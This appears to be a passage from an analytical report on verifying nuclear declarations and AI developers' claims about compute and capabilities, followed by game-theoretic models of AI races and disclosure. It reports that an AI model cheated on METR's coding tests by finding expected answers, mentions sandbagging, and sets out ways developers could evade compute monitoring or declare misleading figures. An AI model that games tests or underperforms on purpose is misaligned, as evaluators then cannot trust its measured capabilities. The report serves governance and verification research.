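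States may also put too much into the closed segment. Nothing can enter it after the declaration, so a cautious government would include everything it might ever need. Podvig and Rodgers concede this, but note that outsiders can inspect almost none of the nuclear powers' material today and so would lose little.

Honest governments also need to be able to correct their figures. The United States first said it had produced 994 tonnes of highly enriched uranium, then raised the figure to 1,045 after checking its records properly. Podvig and Rodgers would let states correct their open-segment figures without penalty. They also suggest that an amnesty could let a government admit to deliberate lies, such as a previous government's, if it explained them fully.

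### Showing compliance without a treaty

Deferred verification would work best under a treaty that banned the production of fissile material for weapons and gave inspectors a legal right to visit the open segment. Patton and Podvig propose demonstrative verification as a way for a state to prove what it can by itself. The state announces a limit, publishes the procedure it will use to show compliance, and relies on commercial satellites and other public tools to let anyone check.

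The main example is a state with 300 missile silos that promises to load no more than 100 of them. The state would not have to say how many missiles it had or which silos held them.

1. The state publishes the names and coordinates of all 300 silos.
2. It makes a private list of 200 empty silos, adds a random number to each entry and publishes the codes.
3. Every six months, on the day before a date fixed in advance, a public source of random numbers picks two entries. One such source, at the University of Chile, uses earthquake signals and data from Santiago's public transport.
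4. The state reveals both entries, and anyone can check them against the published codes. The random numbers then decide which of the two silos it must show.
5. The next day, the state opens that silo to satellites or broadcasts the opening live.

Satellites may not see to the bottom of a silo, but a cover left open for a long time would be good evidence that the silo is empty, since no state is likely to leave a nuclear missile exposed to the weather. For a broadcast, the crew could film without a break as they drive from a recognisable place to the silo, then paint a pattern beside it that satellites could photograph later.

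The example's list of silos is much easier to check for completeness than a list of warheads would be, because silos are large enough for satellites to count. If the state left a silo off its public list, outsiders would probably notice.

Suppose the state secretly loaded 150 silos. If it put 50 of them on its list of 200 empty silos, each demonstration would have a 25 per cent chance of revealing a loaded silo. The spot-check formula gives a 68 per cent chance of exposure within two years and 94 per cent within five. The state could unload 50 missiles before each demonstration and reload them afterwards, but that would mean 100 operations every six months, which Patton and Podvig think others would probably notice.

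A cleverer cheat would list only the 150 silos that really were empty, and enter 50 of them twice. Every silo it opened would then be empty. Patton and Podvig draw two entries so that observers have a chance of seeing the same silo twice, but they concede that the chance is small. In this case it is

$$\frac{100}{200}\times\frac{1}{200}=0.25\text{ per cent}$$

for each demonstration. If the state kept the same list for years, observers could compare entries from different dates and would have a better chance, but the proposal lets it issue a new list whenever it likes. A list with exactly one entry for each of the 300 silos, as in the North Korean grid, would rule out duplicates. Some draws would then reveal a loaded silo, which the state may not want.

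Patton and Podvig think one day's notice is too short for the state to empty a silo, because removing the warheads takes at least several hours and removing the missile takes several more. But those times could add up to less than a day, so it would be safer to draw the silo only a few hours before the demonstration.

The method could suit the United States, which had about 450 silos and 400 silo-based missiles when Patton and Podvig wrote, or China, which had built about 350 silos. China could show that many of its new silos were empty without revealing which ones were loaded. But the demonstration would not cover missiles on submarines or trucks, or show how many warheads each missile carried.

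Patton and Podvig also suggest that a state could place barriers in front of its warhead bunkers during a crisis, so that radar satellites could confirm that nobody had moved the barriers. Rivals could then tell that no warheads had left through the blocked doors, even if they did not know how many were inside.

### Support without adoption

No government is publicly known to have put a declaration of its arsenal in escrow, accepted deferred verification or demonstrated an empty silo in this way. Patton and Podvig only outline field experiments, one of which could use an old launch silo at Baikonur in Kazakhstan if no working missile base were available.

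Governments have paid for some of the research. Germany supported Podvig and Rodgers's report, and the Netherlands and Norway supported Patton and Podvig's. The US National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the American warhead stockpile, sponsored the research behind a journal article based on Glaser and Patton's critique, *Deferred Verification*. Officials have also had chances to hear about the idea. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, records a public discussion of it during the General Assembly's disarmament debates in October 2017. In March 2018, Podvig presented it in Stockholm to a working group of the International Partnership for Nuclear Disarmament Verification, according to Podvig's *Deferred verification* (2018).

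Podvig and Rodgers describe the plutonium and uranium accounts that Britain and the United States have published as a major step towards deferred verification. But those accounts came from the two governments' own auditors, and publishing them did not give foreign inspectors a right to examine the underlying records. The production treaty that would give them that right has been on the agenda since the 1990s. When Podvig and Rodgers wrote, negotiations had not begun, and they called the treaty's prospects "highly uncertain".

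## Which claims about compute and AI capabilities could be checked

An AI developer could seal a list of its chips as easily as a state could seal a list of its warheads, but somebody would still have to check the entries. How hard that would be depends on the claim. Developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic train models by running enormous numbers of arithmetic operations on specialised chips in large data centres. They use the same chips for experiments and for answering customers' requests. Outsiders can sometimes count the physical equipment that provides this computing power, or compute, but measuring what a finished model can do is much harder.

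Two rival developers might exchange six kinds of claim. The last column of the table assumes that neither ever gives a false figure.

| Claim | What a rival could compare it with | How a true claim could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and electrical power | Satellite images, power connections, chip makers' sales | It counts the chips a developer owns and omits those it rents |
| Operations used or planned for a training run | The number of chips and the length of the run; the model, once public | It counts the final run and omits the experiments before it |
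| Split between training, research and serving customers | Cloud contracts, customer traffic, former staff | It describes an unusual week |
| Test scores of an unreleased model | Outside testers; the model, once public | It uses whichever test or scoring rule suits the developer |
| Share of research that AI does | The pace of new models; former staff | It measures code written, not time saved |
| Planned dates | Later releases; orders for chips | It gives the public release and omits earlier use inside the company |

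### What rivals can see of chips and power

Large data centres are hard to hide because they need so much electricity. If each chip, with its share of cooling and other equipment, draws 1.5 kilowatts, a site with 100,000 chips would need 150 megawatts, about as much as 125,000 American homes. A rival who learned the site's power supply, but knew only that each chip drew between 1.2 and 2 kilowatts, could estimate that the site had between 75,000 and 125,000 chips.

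*Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, concludes that states can learn the broad shape of each other's investments in compute and power without cooperation, but cannot reliably learn what the chips are computing. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, by Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), treats satellite images only as a supplement to stronger methods. A state might hide or disperse its data centres, and finding a building does not show how its owner uses it.

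It is better to count the chips themselves. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons from nuclear history and found that several treat advanced chips much like fissile material in arms control, as a scarce input that governments can control. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) also prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres, partly because so few companies make chips.

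In some ways, chips should be easier to account for than plutonium. As with plutonium, what a developer has should equal what it bought minus what it sold or scrapped. But some plutonium can collect in pipes or go out with liquid waste, while chips have serial numbers, their makers have recent invoices, and an inspector can count them without learning how they work. An error of 100 chips in 100,000 would hardly matter, whereas the same proportional error in Russia's plutonium would be enough for more than 20 weapons.

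However, developers can also use chips they don't own. A developer that owns 100,000 chips might rent another 200,000 from cloud companies, some of them abroad. If it declared only the chips it owned, its figure would be true, but its rival would underestimate its computing power by two-thirds. Chip makers' sales records would do little to reveal the rented chips, because they would list the cloud companies as the buyers.

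*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes that cloud companies calculate how many operations each customer has used:

$$C = P\times u\times t\times n,$$

where $P$ is the peak number of operations a chip can do per second, $u$ the share of that peak it achieves, $t$ the number of seconds it works and $n$ the number of chips. The companies would report the totals twice a year to auditors or to the US Bureau of Industry and Security, which controls exports. A customer could divide its work among several providers, so the providers would have to share information. If it used four equally, each would see only a quarter of the total.

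The formula also indicates how well a rival could judge a claim about a training run. Suppose a developer uses 100,000 chips, each with a peak of $10^{15}$ operations per second, at 40 per cent of that peak for 90 days. The run takes

$$10^{15}\times 0.4\times 7.8\times 10^{6}\times 10^{5}\approx 3.1\times 10^{26}$$

operations. A rival that knew the number and type of chips, but only that they ran at 30 to 50 per cent of their peak for 60 to 120 days, would estimate between $1.6\times 10^{26}$ and $5.2\times 10^{26}$. It could reject a claim of $10^{26}$ for that run but not one of $2\times 10^{26}$.

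### Chips that change jobs

A state needs specialised workshops to turn plutonium into warheads or to take warheads apart, but a developer can move many of its chips from serving customers to training a new model by changing the software. The building looks the same from above, and its power use may not show which kind of work the chips are doing. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that large training runs draw high power for long periods, but so do climate simulations and financial modelling. Software that sorts computing jobs by type has done well when the operator cooperates, but nobody has systematically tested it against an operator trying to disguise the work.

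A declared split of compute between uses therefore describes a decision the developer could reverse the next day. Even an honest split is easy to misread. Anthropic disclosed that in a sample week in July 2026, about 6 per cent of the compute it used for AI research went to safety work, and that the share was 12 per cent for research carried out by AI. According to The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next*, the company called these figures conservative because it classed work as capability work if it advanced safety and capability equally.

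Bloomberg's report on the same figures, *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* (Ghaffary), described them as 6 to 12 per cent of the company's "computing resources". But the 6 per cent was a share of research compute only. If research took up half of all Anthropic's compute, safety work would have received 3 per cent of the total. A rival would also want to know whether that week was typical, and couldn't tell from one week's figure.

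Engineers often move between AI companies, and one who used to schedule jobs on a rival's chips might be able to tell whether the rival's declared split of its compute is plausible. But confidentiality agreements limit what former staff may tell a new employer, and their knowledge goes out of date quickly.

### Why compute doesn't limit AI as plutonium limits warheads

A state's plutonium limits how many warheads it can build, and that limit changes only slowly as designs improve. Compute sets no comparable limit on AI capabilities, because developers keep finding ways to get the same result with fewer operations.

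*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every 8 months, with a 95 per cent range of 5 to 14 months, based on models published between 2012 and 2023. In January 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, guessed that efficiency was improving about fourfold a year, which means the compute needed halves every 6 months. If it halves every $h$ months, the share still needed after $m$ months is $2^{-m/h}$.

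| Halving time | Compute needed after one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|
| 5 months | 19% | 4% |
| 6 months | 25% | 6% |
| 8 months | 35% | 13% |
| 14 months | 55% | 30% |

A result that took 100,000 chips would therefore take between 4,000 and 30,000 of the same chips two years later. A rival that knew the exact number of chips could still misjudge what those chips could do by a factor of about eight. The uncertainty may be larger in practice, because Ho and colleagues measured how well models predicted text, which is only a rough guide to how well a current system writes software or does research. One developer may also have found a method that others lack, which a chip count would not reveal.

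Chips resemble reactors more than plutonium because they are a capacity to produce something, and a developer can't save unused chip hours for later. But a finished model is easy to copy. A state that moves a tonne of plutonium to a hidden store has a tonne less in its declared one, whereas a developer that copies a model still has the original, so nobody could draw up a material balance for models.

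Old training runs are also harder to reconstruct than old plutonium production, because graphite preserves a trace of a reactor's whole working life, while an ordinary chip keeps no record of what it has computed. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording evidence of all data entering and leaving a group of chips, which inspectors could later compare with the developer's declared work. Such a system could only cover work done after it was installed.

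Hatz lists further differences that critics have raised: AI has many civilian uses, it is digital and hard to detect, and private companies lead its development. She argues that the comparison is still useful because we also learn something from finding that a successful nuclear policy would not work for AI. The differences here suggest that a declaration of compute would help a rival judge how large a training run a developer could soon carry out, but would help much less in judging what the resulting model could do.

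### Capability has no agreed unit

The clearest example is a test of OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, tried to measure the model's "time horizon". A time horizon is how long a skilled person would need to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that METR used over 100 coding tasks that would take a person between a few minutes and a day.

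The model often cheated, for example by finding the expected answer instead of solving the problem. METR got very different results depending on how it scored those attempts.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

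The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest, although all three come from the same tests of the same model. By comparison, expert estimates of Russia's military plutonium are uncertain by about 9 per cent either way. METR considers none of the three figures robust. It judged that the model was not significantly ahead of the best existing systems, based on the long-term trend and on other test scores that OpenAI had supplied.

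A developer could truthfully report whichever figure suited it. Transformer points out that GPT-5.6 Sol was roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and behind its Claude Mythos at 11.3 hours. The model would have looked far ahead of anything METR had been able to measure if the 270-hour figure were used. Two developers that wanted to exchange such figures would need to agree beforehand on the tasks, the number of attempts and how to treat cheating. Even then, a rival could rarely call a declared figure false, because the interval under METR's usual rule is so wide.

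Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many tests into a single score for each model. According to notes titled *Epoch AI*, Anthropic adapted the method for its own use and added hundreds of tests, most of them internal, so its scores are not directly comparable with Epoch's public ones. A rival that compared the two could rank the models wrongly even if both sets of scores were accurate.

Test scores are also better evidence of what a model can do than of what it can't. A developer can prove that its model solves a problem by letting others watch, just as a state can display a warhead. But it can't use such a demonstration to prove that the model would do no better with more time or better instructions, or that the developer has no stronger model. Harack and colleagues list "sandbagging", in which a model does worse on a test than it could, among the unsolved problems of evaluation.

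### Models that outsiders can't use

Rivals can test each other's public products, but these may lag behind what the companies use themselves. METR and Epoch AI both tested Claude Mythos Preview before its release. METR estimated the model's time horizon at 16 hours or more, close to the limit of what METR's tasks could measure. Transformer's comparison puts Claude Opus 4.6 at about 11 hours, so a rival that judged Anthropic by Opus 4.6 during those tests would have underestimated the company.

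The public version of a model may also do less than the same model inside the company. METR received both a "railfree" version and the final version of GPT-5.6 Sol for its test. Baker and colleagues add that checking public products would miss large private uses, and that a dishonest developer might recognise the tests and give misleading answers.

A statement can be accurate about one model and still leave out a stronger one. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report concluded that the risk of catastrophe from its AI automating research was very low. The conclusion covered Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models, so, as METR pointed out in a footnote to its review, it did not apply to Mythos Preview. A useful declaration would therefore have to cover the developer's most capable model as of a stated date, whether or not that model was for sale.

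### How much of the research AI does

Rivals may care most about whether a developer's AI is speeding up the creation of better AI. In June 2026, Anthropic argued that public tests can't measure this and that direct evidence from inside companies is needed. Three months later, it published some of that evidence in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*.

Its index uses Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0, where AI plays no part in a task, to AL5, where it works without people. At AL4, AI "leads", meaning it can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the company rated its work from internal records, including Slack messages. In August 2026, it placed 26 per cent of its AI research and development at AL4, up from less than 1 per cent in February, and none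 at AL5. In more than 90 per cent of the work, AI at least collaborated with people.

The sharp rise is informative if Anthropic used the same method throughout, but the level is hard to compare with other figures. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, Anthropic acknowledges that companies have no standard method and that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work is risky. Another company could honestly rate the same records and get 15 or 40 per cent.

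Nor does the index measure how much faster the research goes. Suppose AI leads a share $f$ of the work, measured by the time it used to take, and does that share $s$ times faster. If nothing else changes, research as a whole goes faster by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{(1-f)+f/s}.$$

If AI does 26 per cent of the work ($f=0.26$) ten times faster ($s=10$), the work as a whole speeds up by a factor of about 1.3. Even if AI did its share instantly, the factor would be only 1.35, because people would still have to do the other 74 per cent. Similarly, Anthropic's claim that Claude now writes most of the company's code doesn't show how much faster development has become. The Decoder notes that human review of that code has become the bottleneck.

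Outsiders with access can find faults in such claims. METR (2026) reviewed the evidence behind Anthropic's February risk report, including a survey of staff about their use of the model. It criticised the survey's small sample and the framing of its questions, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of other evidence, such as its own tests. A rival given only the conclusion could not have found the mistake or the better evidence.

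Anthropic says it will let independent evaluators from several organisations work inside the company and monitor measures like these. They could check whether Anthropic had applied its method consistently, but they cannot establish the true percentage until people agree on what counts as "leading".

### What inspectors could prove

Proposals for verifying AI agreements face the same two problems as inspections of nuclear stocks. Baker and colleagues divide the task into checking that declared uses of compute are as claimed, which is called correctness in arms control, and checking that there are no undeclared uses in known or hidden data centres, which is called completeness. A developer that wanted to cheat would choose whichever violation was harder to detect. If inspectors had a 95 per cent chance of spotting a false record but only a 30 per cent chance of finding a hidden data centre,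 the developer would build the data centre.

They propose six largely independent layers of verification, each of which could in principle do the whole job.

| Layer | How it would work | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips record traces of their own work for confidential analysis | Buyers may not trust the maker; insecure chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | Devices compare the data passing between chips with the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
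| Analogue sensors | Measurements such as power use show how much computing the declared work must account for | Unsolved technical problems; needs trusted computers for analysis |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations in confidence | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Depends on how well people lie |
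| National intelligence | States use spies, intercepted signals and cyber operations | Hard for third parties to confirm |

The last three layers are closest to ready because they need little new technology. Baker and colleagues expect states to be able to evade the first three until researchers make substantial progress. Their proposals also cover only projects that use thousands of chips for several months, so a small but dangerous project could escape notice.

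The three studies disagree about how far to rely on whistleblowers and interviews. Scher and Thiergart think they are likely to be effective, and Baker and colleagues count them as full layers of verification. Harack and colleagues doubt that an agreement could rest on them alone. The history of weapons declarations gives both sides some support. Insiders exposed the Soviet biological programme and the work on Novichok, but only after years of silence. A secret training run might also need far fewer people, which would leave fewer who could expose it.

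#### Accounting for every hour

Several of the technical proposals depend on compute accounting. A data centre with $n$ chips running for $T$ hours has $nT$ chip-hours available. If inspectors can confirm how the owner used a share $v$ of them, the unexplained remainder is

$$U=nT(1-v).$$

For 100,000 chips over a year, $nT$ is 876 million chip-hours. If inspectors confirmed 95 per cent, the remaining 44 million would be enough to run 20,000 chips for three months. Even at 99 per cent, the remainder would be enough to run 4,000 chips for three months. A gap that would look small in a plutonium account could hide what Baker and colleagues define as large-scale AI development. Honest developers will also have gaps, because chips break down or wait for work, so inspectors would need evidence that chips reported as idle were idle.

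Inspectors could confirm how a developer had used its chips by repeating part of the work. The developer would record its programs, data and intermediate results, and inspectors would rerun pieces of their choosing to see whether the results matched. They would need a data centre that both sides trusted not to leak secrets, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order".

Electrical measurements might help check what chips are being used for without revealing the programs. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, trained a detector on the current that chips draw when idle or doing permitted work. It flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the samples of prohibited training, including training disguised in five ways. As a continuous monitor, it caught all 188 episodes in which an operator had alternated training with permitted work, typically within three seconds.

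The detector raised only one false alarm in 8.8 hours, but at that rate a data centre with 1,000 such monitors would produce about 2,700 a day. The method also depends on an honest initial sample, just as a treaty on warheads depends on an honest baseline. If the operator secretly ran training while inspectors were recording its "permitted" work, the detector could later miss training.

Another approach would limit how chips can be connected. Scher and Thiergart suggest arranging them in groups of, for example, 128, with fast connections within each group and very slow ones to the outside. Each group could still answer customers' questions in text, but the groups could not efficiently train a large model together. A declared split between serving and training would then depend less on the developer's word, because violating the split would require changing the equipment.

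#### How soon this could work

Scher and Thiergart say most of the mechanisms they describe need years of research before they can be used. But they point out that physical access can often replace technology. Inspectors could immediately start visiting data centres, counting the chips and installing cameras to check that none are removed. This would verify declarations about chips much better than claims about what the chips had been used for.

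Harack and colleagues judge that rules on computing in data centres cannot be verified today but could be after five years of serious effort. They think devices that would monitor chips from outside might take only months to design, build and deploy, though they acknowledge many unanswered questions about doing so at scale. They also want all the parties to build and guard a neutral data centre, where software could test one side's secret data and release only the result.

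Such a centre could prove that the model tested was the one the developer had declared. It wouldn't solve METR's problem with GPT-5.6 Sol, because running a test exactly as agreed on a secure computer doesn't establish what the score means. All three studies also assume that governments would force or persuade developers to cooperate. Two companies exchanging claims voluntarily would have much less access.

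### What developers could commit to now

Developers could use cryptographic commitments to commit to some claims before anyone can check them, so that they can't change them later without detection. The best candidate is a register of chips, including rented ones, that lists the serial number, location and owner of each. Inspectors could later compare entries with sales records and visit a random sample. If someone found a cluster missing from the register, the developer could not claim to have listed it.

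A training run is also a good candidate for checking, provided the developer commits to the program, data and intermediate copies of the model as the run proceeds. Inspectors could then repeat parts of the run years later. But a developer that made its commitment only after the run would have had time to invent one that used less compute.

For test scores, a developer could commit to the exact model, the full set of answers and the scoring rule, so that it could not later switch from the 11-hour figure to the 270-hour one if that suited it better. For research automation, it could commit to the underlying records, so that auditors could later rate them by a common method. Both commitments would preserve the evidence but leave open how to interpret it.

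Sealed commitments help least with planned dates. A commitment can prove that a developer wrote down "March", but not that the developer intended to meet that date. Missing the date wouldn't prove the developer lied, because companies change their plans for honest reasons. A developer could also seal several dates separately and later open only the one that turned out right, unless the parties allowed just one entry for each project.

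Timing matters more for declarations about compute than for those about plutonium. An American plutonium figure from 1996 still helps experts estimate the country's stock today. If algorithms improve at the central rate estimated by Ho and colleagues, matching the performance of a training run whose record had been sealed for two years would take only an eighth as much compute as the original run. Developers would have to reveal their figures within months for rivals to act on them. That may be easier for developers than for states, because many of the secrets in an old training run lose their commercial value just as fast.

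## Whether knowing a rival's AI capabilities slows a race or speeds it

Learning what rivals' unreleased models can do may not make developers more careful. The argument for an exchange is that a developer that overestimates what its rival is using internally may drop safety tests to close a gap that doesn't exist. The argument against is that accurate information may be more dangerous than a wrong guess. Two developers that learn they are level also learn that doing slightly less safety work could decide which of them wins, and a developer that learns it is behind may take more risks.

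### How ignorance can make a race safer

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability $x$, drawn at random between 0 and $\mu$, and chooses a safety level $s$ between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is $x-s$, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability $s$. Otherwise it causes a disaster that is equally bad for everyone.

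A team gets 1 point if it wins and its AI works, nothing if there is a disaster, and $1-e$ if a rival's AI works, where $e$ is the teams' enmity. If $e$ is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and if $e$ is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues solved the model for three states of knowledge. Their formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams.

| Enmity $e$ | Range of capability $\mu$ | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Both know both |
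|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

Armstrong and colleagues conclude that information makes an AI race more dangerous, and that the race is safest when teams know nothing about anyone's capabilities, including their own. Each team then has an equal chance of winning and would increase it only slightly by cutting safety.

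But AI developers already know a good deal about their own systems, so an exchange would move them from the fourth column of the table to the fifth. That raises the risk in two rows, lowers it in one and leaves it unchanged in the other. The model therefore gives less support to secrecy between developers than its general conclusion suggests.

A team that knows only its own capability takes large risks if it is weak, and a weak team wins only if its rival is weak too. When both capabilities are known, a strong leader also takes large risks if its rival is close behind. As the range of capability widens, close races become rarer, but races between two weak teams become rarer still, so disclosure does more harm.

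### A wide gap and a narrow one

Suppose that team A has a capability of 1.2, team B has less, and enmity is 0.9. If A knows only its own capability, the model gives it a safety level of

$$s=\frac{x}{1+e}=\frac{1.2}{1.9}=0.63,$$

and A wins with a 37 per cent chance of disaster, whatever B's capability is.

If both capabilities are known, A has to make sure that B would not gain by overtaking it. Let $\Delta$ be the gap between them. To overtake, B must reduce its safety to just below $s-\Delta$, which is then its chance of success. If B lets A win, it gets $(1-e)s$. Overtaking isn't worthwhile if

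$$s-\Delta\le(1-e)s,\qquad\text{that is, if}\qquad s\le\frac{\Delta}{e}.$$

A therefore chooses a safety level of $\Delta/e$, or 1 if the gap is larger than $e$.

| B's capability | Gap | Chance of disaster if each knows only its own | Chance of disaster if both are known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.9 | 37% | 0% |
| 1.1 | 0.1 | 37% | 89% |

A discovers that it has room to be completely safe with the wide gap, but has room for almost no safety with the narrow one. Disclosure makes this race safer if the gap is more than about 0.57.

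A less precise exchange might not prevent the harm. If the teams declared only whether their capability was above or below 1, A would still learn that B was not far behind.

### When luck decides part of the race

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the higher score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck. If $k_i$ is a state's capability minus its safety level, its chance of beating state $j$ is

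$$\frac{e^{mk_i}}{e^{mk_i}+e^{mk_j}},$$

where $e$ is now the mathematical constant 2.718 and $m$ measures how decisive the race is. A lead of 0.1 wins 52 per cent of the time if $m$ is 1, 65 per cent if it is 6 and 88 per cent if it is 20.

As before, the race is at least as safe when no state knows any capability as when each knows only its own. When both capabilities are public, states that find they are far apart compete less, but states that find they are close cut safety to win. Which effect is stronger depends mainly on $m$. With a capability range of 1.44 and enmity of 0.9, public information is safer below about $m=6$ and more dangerous above it.

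Luck reduces the harm from disclosure because a state gains less by cutting safety. If $m$ is 1, a state that is level with its rival and gives up 0.1 of safety raises its chance of winning by only about 2 percentage points. A state that knows only its own capability responds less to luck because, if it is weak, it still takes risks to make up for the lead it thinks its rival probably has.

Even without luck, the good and bad effects can cancel out. With the same range and enmity, Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give a 49.5 per cent chance of disaster whether or not the teams know each other's capabilities.

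Nobody has measured $m$ for AI. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect it to be low early in a technology's development, when researchers don't know what will work, and high when a new technology is a version of an existing one. Successive AI models look more like the second case. But the AI race may have no single finish line, and a lead that rivals erase within months affects the outcome less than it does in theoretical models of races.

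The loser of an AI race, as well as the winner, may be able to cause a disaster. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that this raises the risk in all three cases, because each side benefits less from its own precautions.

### Laggards that gamble

Narrowing the gap between rivals can lower the risk of a race as well as raise it. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a draft paper by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), models states that choose between using a new technology at once and waiting until they understand it better. If enmity is high and the laggard is fairly capable, the laggard cuts corners because it has little chance of winning otherwise, and the risk falls if it catches up. If enmity is moderate or the laggard is very weak, the laggard holds back, and the risk rises if it catches up.

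They compare this to the end of a running race. Runners who are level have little reason to cheat if they might be caught, and those far behind give up. A runner who is only a little behind may see cheating as the only way to win. By this account, it is safer for bitter rivals to learn they are level than for one to learn it is slightly behind, which is the opposite of Armstrong and colleagues' result.

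An experiment supports the idea that falling behind encourages risk. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of people repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. Unsafe development was faster and paid more immediately, but each use raised the risk of a setback, which could reach 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending on the group. Players chose the unsafe option more often when they were behind or when their opponent had just chosen it, and less often when they were ahead.

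These patterns came from exploratory analysis, and the players weren't running AI companies. The experiment also varied the risk, not what players knew about each other, so it doesn't test disclosure directly.

The risk in the experiment was private, whereas the models assume a disaster that harms everyone. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) has language models play a similar game. Each round pays a player 2 points if both are unsafe and only 1 if both are safe, and only the winner of the final prize faces a setback. Such a game can show how people react to losing, but not whether fear of a shared disaster would restrain them.

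### Slowing down together

The strongest recent argument for disclosure is that some firms would slow down if they knew their rivals were doing the same. In January 2026 an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. He answered, "I think so." Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but said such an agreement would be very hard to enforce.

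Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, ask when such firms could slow down without one. In their model, two firms choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a fixed rate. If the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms face a continuing risk of a disaster that would end their profits. The firms can race at full speed or pace themselves, advancing no faster than safety research.

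A firm's progress stays hidden until it deploys the result, so if one firm speeds up, the other can't respond until then. The longer this delay, the more the first firm gains. Suppose a year of full-speed work multiplies a firm's own profits by 7.4 and divides its rival's by 4.5. Assume also that safety research advances at half the speed of racing, that the firms discount future profits at a rate of 0.6 a year, and that the risk is constant whenever AI is ahead of safety research. Solving Fudenberg and Koh's equation then gives the longest delay at which both firms would still pace themselves.

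| Chance of disaster in a year of racing | Longest delay |
|---|---|
| 26% | 2 months |
| 39% | 11 months |
| 55% | 30 months |

At a risk below about 22 per cent, the firms would race even if they saw everything immediately, and above 63 per cent they could pace themselves however long the delay. Disclosure can make a difference only between these figures. The figures are so high partly because the firms in the model care only about their own profits. Firms that also cared about harm to others would slow down at lower risks.

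*Racing to Ruin*, an earlier paper by Fudenberg and Koh (2026), studies firms that can't restart once they stop. If they learn of each other's actions too slowly, they may race until disaster, because a firm that stops can't expect its rival to follow in time. Learning faster usually helps, but if the firms only partly trust each other to act rationally, each may prefer to wait until it sees the other stop. Some improvement in monitoring can then prevent an early stop that was possible before, and only a further improvement makes it possible again.

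### Sharing knowledge in return for restraint

A leader could share discoveries with its rival, which would be more useful to the rival than a figure. In another draft, *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) propose that the leader share some of its discoveries if the laggard stops trying to build the most powerful kind of AI. Each time the leader makes a new discovery, it hands over an older one, so the gap stays the same. If either side breaks the deal, both start racing.

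If the leader shares its knowledge and the laggard stops racing in return, the laggard learns without paying for the research, and the leader no longer has to worry about being overtaken. Both face fewer accidents, because only one of them is trying out new technology. Continued sharing also keeps the laggard close enough to threaten to resume the race, which gives the leader a reason to keep its word. If the leader paid in money instead, the gap would grow until the leader could safely stop paying.

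When the stakes are high, the deal may work only if the gap between leader and laggard is neither too small nor too large. In one example, both accept only when the gap is two discoveries, because a laggard one behind would rather race and a leader three or more ahead would rather not share.

The deal can sometimes work even if the leader can't see whether the laggard is doing secret research. It can also work if the laggard can't see what the leader has discovered, provided the leader shares something on a fixed schedule. The laggard can test a shared technique by using it, which it can't do with a declared test score, but it still wouldn't know what the leader had kept back.

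Stafford and Trager's main precedent is the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which gave states that renounced nuclear weapons access to civilian nuclear technology. But those states also accepted inspections, so the treaty is weak evidence for a deal between developers that can't check each other.

### If the claims may be false

Most of these results assume that whatever a party learns about its rival's capability is true. Emery-Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they take what states know as given and do not ask what states would choose to disclose. The earlier example shows what B could do if A believed whatever B said.

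| B's true capability | What A believes | A's safety level | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1.1 | 0.11 | 89% |
| 1.1 | 0.3 | 1 | About 10%; B wins |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 1 | 0% |
| 0.3 | 1.3 | 0.01 | 99% |

If B is close behind A, it gains a lot by understating its capability. A then thinks it has nothing to fear and takes every precaution, so B can overtake it with a safety level of almost 0.9. The race is much safer than it would be if B told the truth.

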